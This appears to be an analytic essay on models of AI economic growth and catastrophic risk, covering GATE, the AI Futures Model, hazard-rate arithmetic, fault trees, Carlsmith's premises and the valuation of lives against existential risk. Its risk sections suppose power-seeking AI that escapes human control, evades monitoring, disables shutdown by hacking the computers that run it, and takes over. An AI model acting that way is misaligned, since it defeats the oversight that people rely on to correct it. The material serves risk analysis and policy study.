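If λ is larger than φ, progress accelerates without any new chips. If it is smaller, progress slows. Epoch uses a λ of about 0.4 when it measures research effort in labour instead of money, an estimate based mainly on the chess program Stockfish. With φ at 0.32, each doubling of software efficiency would make growth about 6 per cent faster. But researchers also need chips for experiments, and the number of chips is fixed in this example. If this limit halved λ, each doubling would make growth about 8 per cent slower. A software explosion therefore depends on a small difference between λ and φ, and nobody has measured either well.

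Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed GATE for Epoch, thought its treatment of this feedback was a fatal weakness because the model effectively leaves out the possibility that AI researchers will be faster or better than human ones. He also found GATE's 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than his own median expectation. He spent only about three hours on the review and skimmed parts of the paper, but Potlogea and Ho report the same criticism from other AI researchers. The economists who find GATE too extreme and the AI researchers who find it too conservative mostly object to different parts of the model, so both could be right.

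The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, models the feedback directly. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will reach certain milestones. An important one is the automated coder, which *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

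The forecasters first estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The original version based this on "time horizon", the length of coding task that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. Once AI can code, it helps researchers run more experiments. It also develops "research taste", the ability to choose experiments worth running, and replaces researchers whose taste is worse than its own. The model multiplies research taste by the rate of experiments to get total research effort E, and software efficiency then grows at the rate

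S^(−β) × E

where β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. The quality of AI researchers matters here as well as their number, which is what Greenblatt found missing in GATE.

Adding this feedback does not necessarily make the forecast dates earlier. The December 2025 version put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's earlier model, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The 2026 update moved the date slightly earlier.

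This approach makes the results depend heavily on a few judgments. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for its sensitivity to one parameter, which determines whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially. Changing this parameter can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR suspects that time horizon is too loosely defined to settle the parameter's value, and that direct estimates of how much AI speeds up work would narrow the range. METR's own model is simpler, partly because it treats research taste and software engineering as a single skill.

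### Who gets the gains

GATE has one household and one world economy, so it cannot show who gains and who loses. Benzell and Ye (2024), in *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, instead took the pace of AI as given and traced its effects across 17 regions covering 99 per cent of the world's population. Each region has people of every age, three skill groups, a government that taxes and spends, and companies that can keep their old technology or switch to an automated one that needs more capital and less labour.

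In the main scenario, labour's share of American income falls ten times faster than it otherwise would. By 2050, American output is over 70 per cent higher than in the baseline, while world output is almost unchanged. American companies automate immediately because labour is expensive and capital is cheap. That raises demand for investment, and people save less because they expect to be richer, so interest rates rise around the world. Companies in poorer countries then find automation too expensive and lose investment to the countries that are automating. China does not adopt the newest technology until 2046.

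Who gains within the United States depends on which workers the technology favours. In the main scenario, an American born in 2020 into the lowest-earning 76 per cent is 49 per cent better off over a lifetime than in the baseline, and one born into the top 4 per cent is 70 per cent better off. If the technology also strongly favours the most skilled, every low-skilled American born before 2060 is worse off than they would be without it.

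The model can also be used to compare policies for sharing the gains. A payment of $5,000 a year to every American, funded by a progressive income tax, makes the bottom 76 per cent considerably better off and lowers output in 2050 by about 2 to 3 per cent. Funding the payment through a corporate tax could be disastrous for a country acting alone, because highly automated companies would move abroad.

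Over 70 per cent more output by 2050 means about two percentage points of extra growth a year, which is tiny compared with GATE's results. But Benzell and Ye chose the speed of automation themselves, so their model provides no evidence that GATE's pace is wrong. The model does show that the economic cost of slowing AI may differ greatly between countries. A slowdown that greatly reduces growth in the United States might have little effect on growth in China or India before 2050, or even increase it.

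### What GATE leaves out

Epoch lists many omissions from GATE, some of which lower its projected growth while others raise it. The model has no technological progress outside AI, so AI never helps to invent a better battery or drug. Including this would make growth even faster. Other omissions raise projected growth. The model ignores shortages of training data and limits on how far companies can split a training run across more chips. It also does not distinguish mental from physical work, though Epoch AI acknowledges in *GATE* (2025), its announcement of the model, that software will probably need robots and other equipment to do some jobs. The model includes no new kinds of work and no laws that reserve jobs, such as judge, for humans. In *On not feeling the AGI*, Mowshowitz argues that leaving out regulatory and social friction removes the questions that matter most if AI does not take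 off quickly.

He also notes that GATE ignores the chance of humanity losing control of AI or dying out. Its equations contain no probability of catastrophe, and population grows at the same rate however capable AI becomes. The model also omits misuse of AI, such as building a weapon or attacking a power grid. It has no rival actors, because a single planner makes every decision for the whole world. Epoch lists competition between AI companies among the model's omissions, but mainly because competition affects investment and prices.

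Epoch suggests that users can cap training runs in GATE to imitate regulation. But in the basic version the planner has already chosen the best possible path for consumption, so a cap only removes options and can never raise welfare, however dangerous AI might be in reality. In the earlier rule for slowing down, (p − q) × D > C, GATE can help only with C, the cost of delay. The left side is zero in GATE because Epoch left danger out of the model. If AI adds 12 percentage points to annual growth, a one-year slowdown leaves output about 11 per cent lower in each later year for as long as that growth continues. If it adds 0.3 points, the loss is about 0.3 per cent.

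## Modelling the risk of catastrophe

GATE can estimate the economic cost of a slowdown, but not p and q, the probabilities of catastrophe at full speed and with a year's delay. Modellers estimate these in two main ways. One treats risk as building up month by month, as the risk of a crash does for someone who drives to work every day. The other breaks a catastrophe down into the events that would have to happen first and assigns a probability to each. The probabilities in both kinds of model are judgments. Several examples below use invented numbers, labelled as such, to show the arithmetic.

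### Adding up hazard

The hazard rate is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year. The probability of a catastrophe within the year is slightly lower, about 11 per cent, because an irreversible catastrophe in March rules out another in June. In general,

P = 1 − exp(−H)

where H is cumulative hazard and P is the probability of catastrophe. The formula comes from multiplying chances of survival. Over a very short time dt, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1 − λ × dt, where λ is the hazard rate at that moment. Multiplying these chances over the whole period gives exp(−H).

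Solving the formula for the cumulative hazard gives H = −ln(1 − P). H is ln 4, or about 1.39, for a probability of 75 per cent, 0.69 for 50 per cent and 0.05 for 5 per cent. Halving the hazard cuts a 5 per cent risk almost in half, but reduces a 75 per cent risk only to 50 per cent.

Hazards from different sources can also be added. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a rule that would let each of three leading companies impose an average existential risk of about 1 per cent a month. Over 18 months, the cumulative hazard would be 3 × 0.01 × 18 = 0.54, which gives a 42 per cent probability of existential catastrophe. The total risk under a monthly limit depends on how long development takes. If the companies took 30 months to reach the same capabilities at the same monthly risk, the probability would be 59 per cent.

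When the hazard itself is uncertain, the probability of catastrophe should be calculated for each possible value of H and then averaged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that H is equally likely to be 0.1 or 2, depending on how hard AI is to control. The probability of catastrophe is then the average of 10 per cent and 86 per cent, which is 48 per cent. Using the average H of 1.05 would wrongly give 65 per cent. The months are not independent, because the difficulty of controlling AI affects the hazard in all of them. Getting through the early months is therefore evidence that the hazard is low. If the hazard is constant over time, surviving the first half of the period raises the probability that H is 0.1 from 50 to 72 per cent.

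### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

State hazard is danger that builds up the longer AI stays at a given level of capability. Running a dangerous model for two months gives it twice as many chances to cause a disaster as running it for one. Step hazard is danger that comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. One example is the danger of switching on a new model whose behaviour nobody yet understands. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) calls step hazard "transition risk" and treats it separately from state hazard.

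A slowdown affects state hazard and step hazard differently. In the following invented example, state hazard is 0.02 a month and the total step hazard of reaching the final capability level is 0.6.

| | State hazard | Step hazard | Cumulative hazard | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 62% |
| 36 months, no new safety knowledge | 0.72 | 0.60 | 1.32 | 73% |
| 36 months, all hazard halved | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 48% |

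Taking twice as long without learning anything is worse than going at full speed, because people are exposed to dangerous systems for longer. The slowdown reduces the overall risk only if safety research during the extra time cuts the hazard by more than 27 per cent. That threshold would rise to 50 per cent if all the danger were state hazard, and any reduction would be enough if it were all step hazard. The last row overstates the slowdown's benefit, since it applies the full effect of the research from the first month.

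Some models contain only one kind of hazard. In the economist Charles Jones's model, as *'The AI Dilemma'* summarises it, society decides how long to leave AI switched on. Each year it stays on brings fast growth and a fixed risk of extinction. All the risk is state hazard, so in this version society can reduce it only by switching AI off sooner.

Damon Binder's 2021 model of when to deploy a superintelligent system, one far more capable than humans, has both kinds, but its state hazard comes from outside AI. Humanity faces a background extinction rate r from threats such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. It can deploy the system at any time t, and a(t) is the probability that the system is safe. A safe system removes every other danger, and an unsafe one kills everyone. The chance of a good outcome is then

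exp(−r × t) × a(t)

Waiting helps as long as the annual percentage growth of a(t) exceeds r. Suppose that research reduces the danger of deployment by 10 per cent a year and that r is 0.1 per cent a year. It is then best to deploy when the danger has fallen to about 1 per cent. A government that fears for its own survival and puts r at 1 per cent would deploy when the danger has fallen to about 9 per cent.

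Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could increase the risk to humanity. If the technique cut the risk of catastrophe from deployment from 12 to 8 per cent, the frightened government would deploy at once, although everyone else would be better off if it waited. But without the technique, that government would still deploy in the model less than three years later, at a risk of 9 per cent. The technique therefore does harm only if something, such as a treaty, would have stopped the government in the meantime.

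### Gan's model of a single AI company

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes state and step hazard in a model of a company that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The model starts at the automated coder milestone, when AI can fully automate software engineering, and ends with AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability F runs from 0 to 1 over this period.

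With the settings of Gan's main scenario, capability grows at the rate

dF/dt = θ × 10^F × √(x × K)

K is the company's computing power, which doubles every six months. x is the share it spends on capability research, and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed. Quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. The term 10^F represents AI speeding up AI research, so with the same compute, the final system does research ten times as fast as the first one. At full speed, research accelerates 28-fold over the period, and the company covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months.

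Safety knowledge S, the accumulated results of safety research, grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05))

where s is the share of compute spent on safety research and 0.05 is its usual value. The constant σ is 0.086 a month, which means that a month of research at the usual share removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. Half of this progress needs no dedicated compute because, for example, a company learns from watching the models it has already released. The other half has diminishing returns. Putting all compute into safety research increases its share twentyfold but makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

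The hazard rate combines the two:

λ = (h + k × dF/dt) × exp(−S)

Here h is the state hazard per month and k is the step hazard per unit of capability. Both rise with F. Every gain of 0.69 in S halves the hazard of all later models. Adding up λ over the whole period gives H.

This equation makes strong assumptions about safety knowledge and speed. Safety knowledge reduces state and step hazard by the same proportion, and in the main scenario it never goes out of date, so whatever researchers learn from today's models works just as well on far stronger ones. The equation also makes step hazard proportional to speed, so a company that rushes is in no more danger per step than a careful one with the same safety knowledge. If rushed companies test their models less thoroughly, slowing down has a benefit that the equation leaves out.

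Five inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project:

- the period lasts 18 months at full speed
- at full speed it carries a 75 per cent probability of irreversible AI takeover
- a system of outside risk assessments and legal limits would lower that to about 40 per cent
- there are three leading companies
- China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped

The AI Futures Project offered the first four "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. Gan supplied most of the rest as illustrative assumptions, including the compute shares, the tenfold research speed-up, an even split between state and step hazard at full speed, and a ninefold rise in hazard per unit of capability between the start and the end. That last assumption puts three-quarters of the danger in the upper half of the capability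 range. At full speed the hazard rate climbs from 0.005 to 1.2 a month. If it stayed at 1.2 for one more month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be 70 per cent.

Even the 8.3 per cent for safety research comes from these judgments, not from any measurement of research. Gan treated the system of risk limits as a 12-month pause at the start, with the company's computing power held constant, and found the value of σ that lowers the probability from 75 to 40 per cent. A year of learning at that rate multiplies later hazard by 0.36, reducing it from 1.39 to 0.49. The pause itself adds 0.02, and the total of 0.51 corresponds to a probability of 40 per cent. If the AI Futures Project had guessed 60 per cent instead of 40, safety research would appear much less productive and longer pauses would look worse.

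The 75 per cent is also high compared with other estimates. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of AI takeover at about 50 per cent if people build AI as fast as they can, which implies half the cumulative hazard of a 75 per cent chance. Gan cites a forecasting group's estimate of 25 per cent by 2100 and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. These figures don't all describe the same event over the same period, so they aren't interchangeable. Gan uses the scenario's numbers to work out what one group's judgments imply for policies such as pauses, minimum safety budgets and risk ceilings, and says explicitly that the numbers are not estimates.

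### Fault trees

Hazard equations do not describe how a catastrophe would happen, so they cannot help an official choose between better monitoring and a more reliable off switch. Written accounts of AI disasters describe this, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that they are hard to use for ranking safeguards, setting risk thresholds or comparing policies. Fault trees can help with these tasks. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power use them to work out how combinations of failures could make a whole system fail.

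The analyst starts with the disaster, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, while an OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to produce the top event, but would not be if any one of them were removed.

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) applies fault trees to an AI that improves itself until it far surpasses humans. It combines the trees with influence diagrams, which business and government analysts use to show how decisions affect uncertain events. Each policy decision, such as funding a safeguard, has its own node, with arrows to the events it could make less likely.

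In a small invented tree, an AI takes over if it seeks power against its developers' wishes, the monitoring system misses this and the shutdown system fails. These events have probabilities of 30, 20 and 20 per cent respectively. If they are independent, the probability of takeover is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 1.2 per cent.

But the monitoring and shutdown systems may run on the same computers. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI has hacked those computers, which would disable both systems. The probability that both fail is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 13.6 per cent, and the probability of takeover rises to 4.1 per cent. The hack adds a second minimal cut set with only two members, a power-seeking AI and hacked computers, and this set accounts for most of the risk. The developer should move the shutdown system to separate computers before making either system more reliable.

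A fault tree can therefore handle dependence between failures, but only if the analyst thinks of the common cause and draws it. Failures that tend to occur together make the top event more likely at an AND gate and less likely at an OR gate. For example, if any one of three independent failures at an OR gate would lead to disaster, and each has a 10 per cent probability, the total probability is 27 per cent. If the same accident causes all three failures, the total is 10 per cent.

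An ordinary fault tree also doesn't represent time, so it cannot directly compare 18 months of development with 36. Event trees offer a way to connect it to a hazard rate. An event tree starts with an incident and branches according to whether each safeguard works. If AI systems try to escape human control once every two months on average, and all the safeguards fail in 4 per cent of attempts, the hazard rate is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 a month, the state hazard in the earlier example. These numbers are also invented, but researchers could count escape attempts long before any of them led to a catastrophe. The 4 per cent would be harder to estimate, especially for future systems that are better at escaping.

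### Carlsmith's chain of premises

A chain of premises describes a single route to disaster in which every step must occur. The best-known example is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of how likely it was that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
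|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, capable AI that makes plans and understands its strategic situation | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This leaves humanity permanently without power | 40% | 5.4% |
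| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result was about 5 per cent, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10 per cent in 2022. All the figures are his personal judgments.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct even though the premises depend on one another, because each probability is conditional on the premises before it. But these conditional probabilities are hard to judge. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that a disaster requires three safeguards to fail. Each fails with a probability of 10 per cent in a careful world and 90 per cent in a careless one, so its overall chance of failing is 50 per cent. The chance that all three fail is 36.5 per cent, almost three times the 12.5 per cent that comes from treating the failures as independent. Once the first safeguard has failed, the world is probably careless, so the chance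 that the second fails is 82 per cent. If both have failed, the chance that the third fails is 89 per cent. People who don't raise their later estimates in this way will understate the risk.

This is one reason for the objection that long chains make disasters look too unlikely, an error that the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He also thinks people are reluctant to assign probabilities close to 100 per cent. If someone gives every step 80 per cent out of caution, six steps give a combined probability of 26 per cent and ten steps give 11 per cent. An analyst could make any outcome look improbable by dividing it into more steps. The chain also leaves out disasters that happen in other ways.

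Defenders of chains can reply that splitting a step should not change the answer. If a premise has a probability of 40 per cent, its two halves might have probabilities of 80 and 50 per cent, and the product is still 40 per cent. If someone's total falls after a split, the split has exposed an error in at least one of their estimates. Caution can also bias the result in the other direction. Someone could list six things that must all go right for humanity to stay safe, give each 80 per cent, and conclude that disaster has a probability of 74 per cent. The remedy is to write the argument both ways and investigate any difference. A chain also helps two people whose overall estimates are 5 and 75 per cent find the premises they disagree about.

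I think the omission of other routes to catastrophe is a stronger reason to distrust the total than the number of steps, because estimating the six numbers more carefully cannot correct for it.

### MTAIR and the map of disagreements

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project, which published its summary report in 2022, extended an earlier diagram of the main disagreements in AI safety into a network of linked questions. The network covers how people might build AI with human-level abilities, how fast it could improve, whether training could produce systems with goals of their own, which kinds of safety research might help, and how control could fail.

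A network handles dependence between factors better than a single chain of steps. For instance, the speed of AI progress affects both how much time safety researchers have and whether one AI system could gain a decisive lead. Someone using a chain has to remember this connection when estimating each step. A network links one node for speed to the nodes for both of these factors, so revising the estimate of speed updates every result that depends on it.

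This approach requires many judgments. If a yes-or-no question depends on five others, it needs a separate probability for each of the 32 possible combinations of their answers. MTAIR's software could accept such estimates, but the MTAIR report's main product was the map. The map is therefore useful for finding out why two experts disagree, but much less useful for deciding whether a one-year slowdown is better than a two-year one.

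### Misuse, concentrated power and gradual harm

The models discussed here mostly concern AI that escapes human control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) classes this as a malfunction and also covers malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and systemic risks, such as harm to the labour market. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that fear of misaligned AI has diverted attention from the more obvious danger of how people may use these tools. Its claim that misalignment is an incoherent concept goes too far, since a model only has to define the event whose probability it estimates. But its point about attention applies to Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which treats the danger as misalignment. Although the paper mentions misuse as one source of state hazard, its equation lets the same safety knowledge reduce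 the entire hazard.

That can change the assessment of a slowdown. An AI that follows instructions perfectly will also follow a terrorist's, unless its developers have found a way to make it refuse. If the example with 18 and 36 months includes an invented misuse hazard of 0.01 a month that alignment research does not reduce, the probability of catastrophe is 68 per cent for the fast path and 64 per cent for the slow one with all other hazard halved. The slowdown still reduces the risk, but by less than a third as much as it did without the misuse hazard.

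Concentration of power is harder to include because success at alignment can contribute to it. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* reports the AI Futures Project's warning that a dictator or a few company heads could end up in control even if alignment succeeds. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) adds that measures against one bad scenario can make another more likely, especially when they trade control against the distribution of power. Restricting advanced AI to two licensed companies might reduce misuse but give those companies dangerous influence. A fault tree could include misuse and concentration of power under an OR gate, with the licensing decision lowering the probability of the first and raising that of the second. Gan's single hazard rate would hide this trade-off unless the modeller split the rate into separate terms.

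Gradual harm is hard to represent in any model that needs a definite event. The AI Futures Project admits that even a takeover would be hard to date, because AI might gain power in many small steps. A company's chief executive could lose the ability to switch off its data centre long before the government lost the ability to close the company. A model that dates the catastrophe to the later moment could count a world as safe when no one could still save it, but the earlier moment may be vague or disputed. Slow harms such as mass unemployment or the decline of democratic control may have no such moment. A modeller could track them as a growing stock of damage, much as DICE tracks carbon, but would then have to decide how much each additional unit reduces welfare.

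## Valuing lives, survival and other benefits that have no price

The rule for slowing down, (p − q) × D > C, still needs a value for D, the damage a catastrophe would do, because the earlier example used an invented one. Economists have standard ways to value things that nobody buys, such as a longer life. They developed these methods for road barriers and medicines, which save a few people out of many, and all of them have problems when applied to a catastrophe that would kill everyone.

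### Prices for small risks

The value of a statistical life is the amount people will pay to avoid a small risk of death, scaled up to one death. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that raises their chance of dying each year by 1 in 10,000. Together they receive an extra $10 million a year, and on average one more of them dies, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. American agencies use figures of roughly this size to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

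If a typical worker has 40 years left, $10 million comes to $250,000 for each year of life. With consumption of about $40,000 a year, each year of life is worth roughly six times annual consumption. Charles Jones uses this ratio in his work on AI.

The scaling stops making sense for large risks. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of 1 in 10,000 would have to pay $100,000 to avoid a risk of 1 in 100 and $10 million to avoid certain death, which very few people have. At $10 million each, the total for all 340 million Americans would be more than a hundred times the country's annual output. The method also treats equal numbers of expected deaths as equally bad, whether they come from separate accidents or a single catastrophe. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people has the same expected toll as 8,000 accidents that each kill one person, but after the accidents,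 families and governments survive and future generations can still be born.

Health officials often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) rather than money. A year in full health counts as 1 and a year of illness as a fraction. To find the fraction, researchers may ask patients how much of a remaining year they would give up to be healthy. A patient who would give up three months has a quality of life of 0.75. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year for excellent health. People who answered on the patients' behalf underestimated how much the patients valued their time, so the result depends on who answers.

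QALYs make a delayed cure and a catastrophe directly comparable. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Suppose, very optimistically, that AI would give each of them another 40 healthy years. A one-year delay then loses 2.5 billion QALYs. A catastrophe that killed eight billion people with an average of 40 years left would lose 320 billion. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.8 percentage points. But this count excludes people whom the catastrophe would prevent from being born, and including them could reduce the threshold to almost nothing.

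### Adding up people and generations

A social welfare function combines the well-being of many people into one number. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) compares three classic versions by considering what a very powerful AI would do if it maximised each one. An AI that maximised total well-being might create as many people as possible, with lives barely worth living. One that maximised average well-being might keep the population small, through birth control or killing. One that maximised the well-being of the worst-off person would redistribute money until everyone had the same income.

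Average well-being is also undefined after extinction, so Growiec and Prettner assign extinction a value of zero. They assign the same value to a life at bare subsistence, and this choice greatly affects their results.

Modellers also have to compare people living at different times. The standard tool is a formula that goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + η × g

Here r is the discount rate for consumption, ρ is pure impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption per person and η, as in GATE, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. With ρ at 1 per cent, η at 1.5 and g at 2 per cent, r is 4 per cent, and a loss of $1 million in a hundred years counts as about $18,000 today. If AI raised growth to 20 per cent, r would be 31 per cent, and the same loss ten years away would count as $45,000.

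The discount rate includes a growth term because a richer person will miss a dollar less. That reasoning fails for extinction, which leaves nobody to be richer. To value survival, an analyst has to discount well-being itself, using ρ alone. A constant level of well-being that lasts for ever is worth as much as 33 undiscounted years of it if ρ is 3 per cent, and 1,000 years if ρ is 0.1 per cent. Nicholas Stern used 0.1 per cent in his climate review and justified even that rate by the chance that humanity would not survive. The choice of ρ can therefore change D thirtyfold, and no experiment can settle it, because it is partly a moral judgment about how much future people matter.

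People who treat extinction as a reason to discount, and who believe that humanity faces a constant extinction risk of 1 per cent a year, should add about 1 percentage point to ρ. Paradoxically, this makes them value the future less, including the future that preventing extinction would save. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an earlier paper by Growiec and Prettner, argues that extinction risk increases impatience more than an equal risk of individual death does. People who care about their descendants can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but having children doesn't protect against extinction. A policy model can avoid this paradox by adding only background risks, such as asteroids, to ρ. It should separately calculate any risk that the policy can change, as Gan's model does with its hazard rate.

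### How much risk a richer world can justify

Suppose AI would raise everyone's consumption tenfold but might first kill everyone. To find the highest acceptable risk, set today's consumption at 1 and extinction at zero. With logarithmic utility, the well-being from a year of consumption c is

u(c) = 6 + ln c

The 6 makes a year of life worth six times a year's consumption at today's level. Tenfold consumption gives 6 + 2.3 = 8.3. The gamble breaks even when

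(1 − x) × 8.3 = 6

so the highest acceptable risk x is about 28 per cent.

Many economists think extra consumption loses value faster than this. A common assumption is a relative risk aversion of 2, which gives

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

Today's well-being is still 6, but tenfold consumption raises it only to 6.9, and the highest acceptable risk falls to 13 per cent. Well-being never exceeds 7, however rich people become, so no gain in consumption can justify a risk above 1/7, or about 14 per cent.

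| Rise in consumption | Highest acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Highest acceptable risk, relative risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10% | 8% |
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% |
| Hundredfold | 43% | 14.2% |
| Unlimited | Anything below 100% | 14.3% |

Jones used the same two utility functions in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), his model of when to switch AI off. In his main illustration, he assumes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction. Society should switch AI off when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the expected loss from another year of risk then equals the 10 per cent gain in consumption. With logarithmic utility, that happens after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk has reached 33 per cent. With a relative risk aversion of 2, it happens after four and a half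 years, when consumption is up 57 per cent and the total risk is about 4 per cent.

The acceptable risk is higher if AI also makes people live longer. With a relative risk aversion of 2, a tenfold rise in consumption combined with a doubling of remaining lifespan would justify a risk of 57 per cent, if later years count as much as earlier ones. This is because extra money is worth less to people as they get richer, while extra years can keep their full value. Anyone who expects AI mainly to make people richer should therefore accept much less risk than someone who expects it to cure ageing.

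After examining whether to accept AI's existential risk, Jones estimated how much to spend on reducing it in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American output per head. Spread over 20 years, that would be more than 5 per cent of output a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its output because of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. The $100,000 is an upper limit because it assumes that the risk is eliminated, and safety spending may not work. When Jones allows for this, the best level of spending in his model is still at least 1 per cent of output a year in most of the cases he considers, even without counting future generations.

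### The planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner reach a much more cautious result. They assume that explosive growth requires AI to take over the important decisions, since slow human managers would otherwise hold the economy back. Consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year for ever without a takeover, but might grow by 30 per cent a year if an aligned AI takes over. If a misaligned AI takes over, it kills everyone immediately. They calculate the highest probability of this outcome that a benevolent planner would accept, but do not estimate how likely it is.

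The table gives their results for 30 per cent growth and a 3 per cent discount rate. The last column assumes that extinction is certain to follow a takeover and shows how late extinction would have to come for the planner to go ahead.

| Relative risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | 20 years |
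| 1 (logarithmic) | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 (their preferred value) | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

They also consider an AI that starts out aligned but cannot be corrected when its goals later turn out to be wrong. If this would cause extinction after 50 years, the planner in their preferred case accepts about a 1.2 per cent chance of this happening. If the danger keeps growing with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never accepts the AI.

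Much of the drop from 45 to 0.28 per cent comes from the choice of zero point, so it is not strong evidence that risk aversion alone determines the acceptable risk. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of subsistence, and their logarithmic results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. At a risk aversion of 1.5, people already enjoy 99.5 per cent of the greatest well-being that any amount of consumption could bring. A year of life is then worth about 430 times annual consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's work. Using 6 instead raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 to about 16 per cent, which is close to the 14 per cent limit in the simpler example, despite the different risk aversion and the added growth.

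Their results on spending are less fragile. With logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. Using Jones's value of life would lower this only to about 80 per cent. It stays this high because the planner is protecting a future in which consumption grows by 30 per cent a year. For comparison, Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Their calculation is a good argument for spending far more than that, but it doesn't show how much risk each extra dollar would remove.

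### Bostrom's case for people alive today

Bostrom counts years of life instead of money. He takes a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. He also sets aside questions he calls "arcane", such as whether digital minds have moral status. He argues that refusing to build superintelligence is not safe for people alive today, because they will all die anyway. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal disease.

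The simplest version allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A launch that kills everyone with probability x raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

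Few governments would face a choice between now and never. Once it is possible to wait, the acceptable risk falls sharply. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk at launch starts at p₀ and declines at a rate r as safety research advances. Expected years of life from a launch at time t are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40, and m₁ is the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. The first term counts the years people live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, multiplied by the 1,400 years that follow. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

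(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, this threshold is about 19 per cent. With an assumed starting risk of 50 per cent, the best wait is then 9.4 years. If research cuts the risk by 50 per cent a year, people should wait 3.9 years and launch when the risk reaches 3 per cent. If it cuts the risk by only 1 per cent a year, they should launch at once, because too many would die before the risk fell much. Waits are longest when the initial risk is large and research reduces it fairly slowly.

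Bostrom then refines the model by discounting later years, assuming that life after a successful launch is better, and letting each extra year count for slightly less than the one before. The table applies his formulas to the same example, in which the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best wait | Risk at launch |
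|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Discount rate of 3 per cent | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Extra years count for less | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

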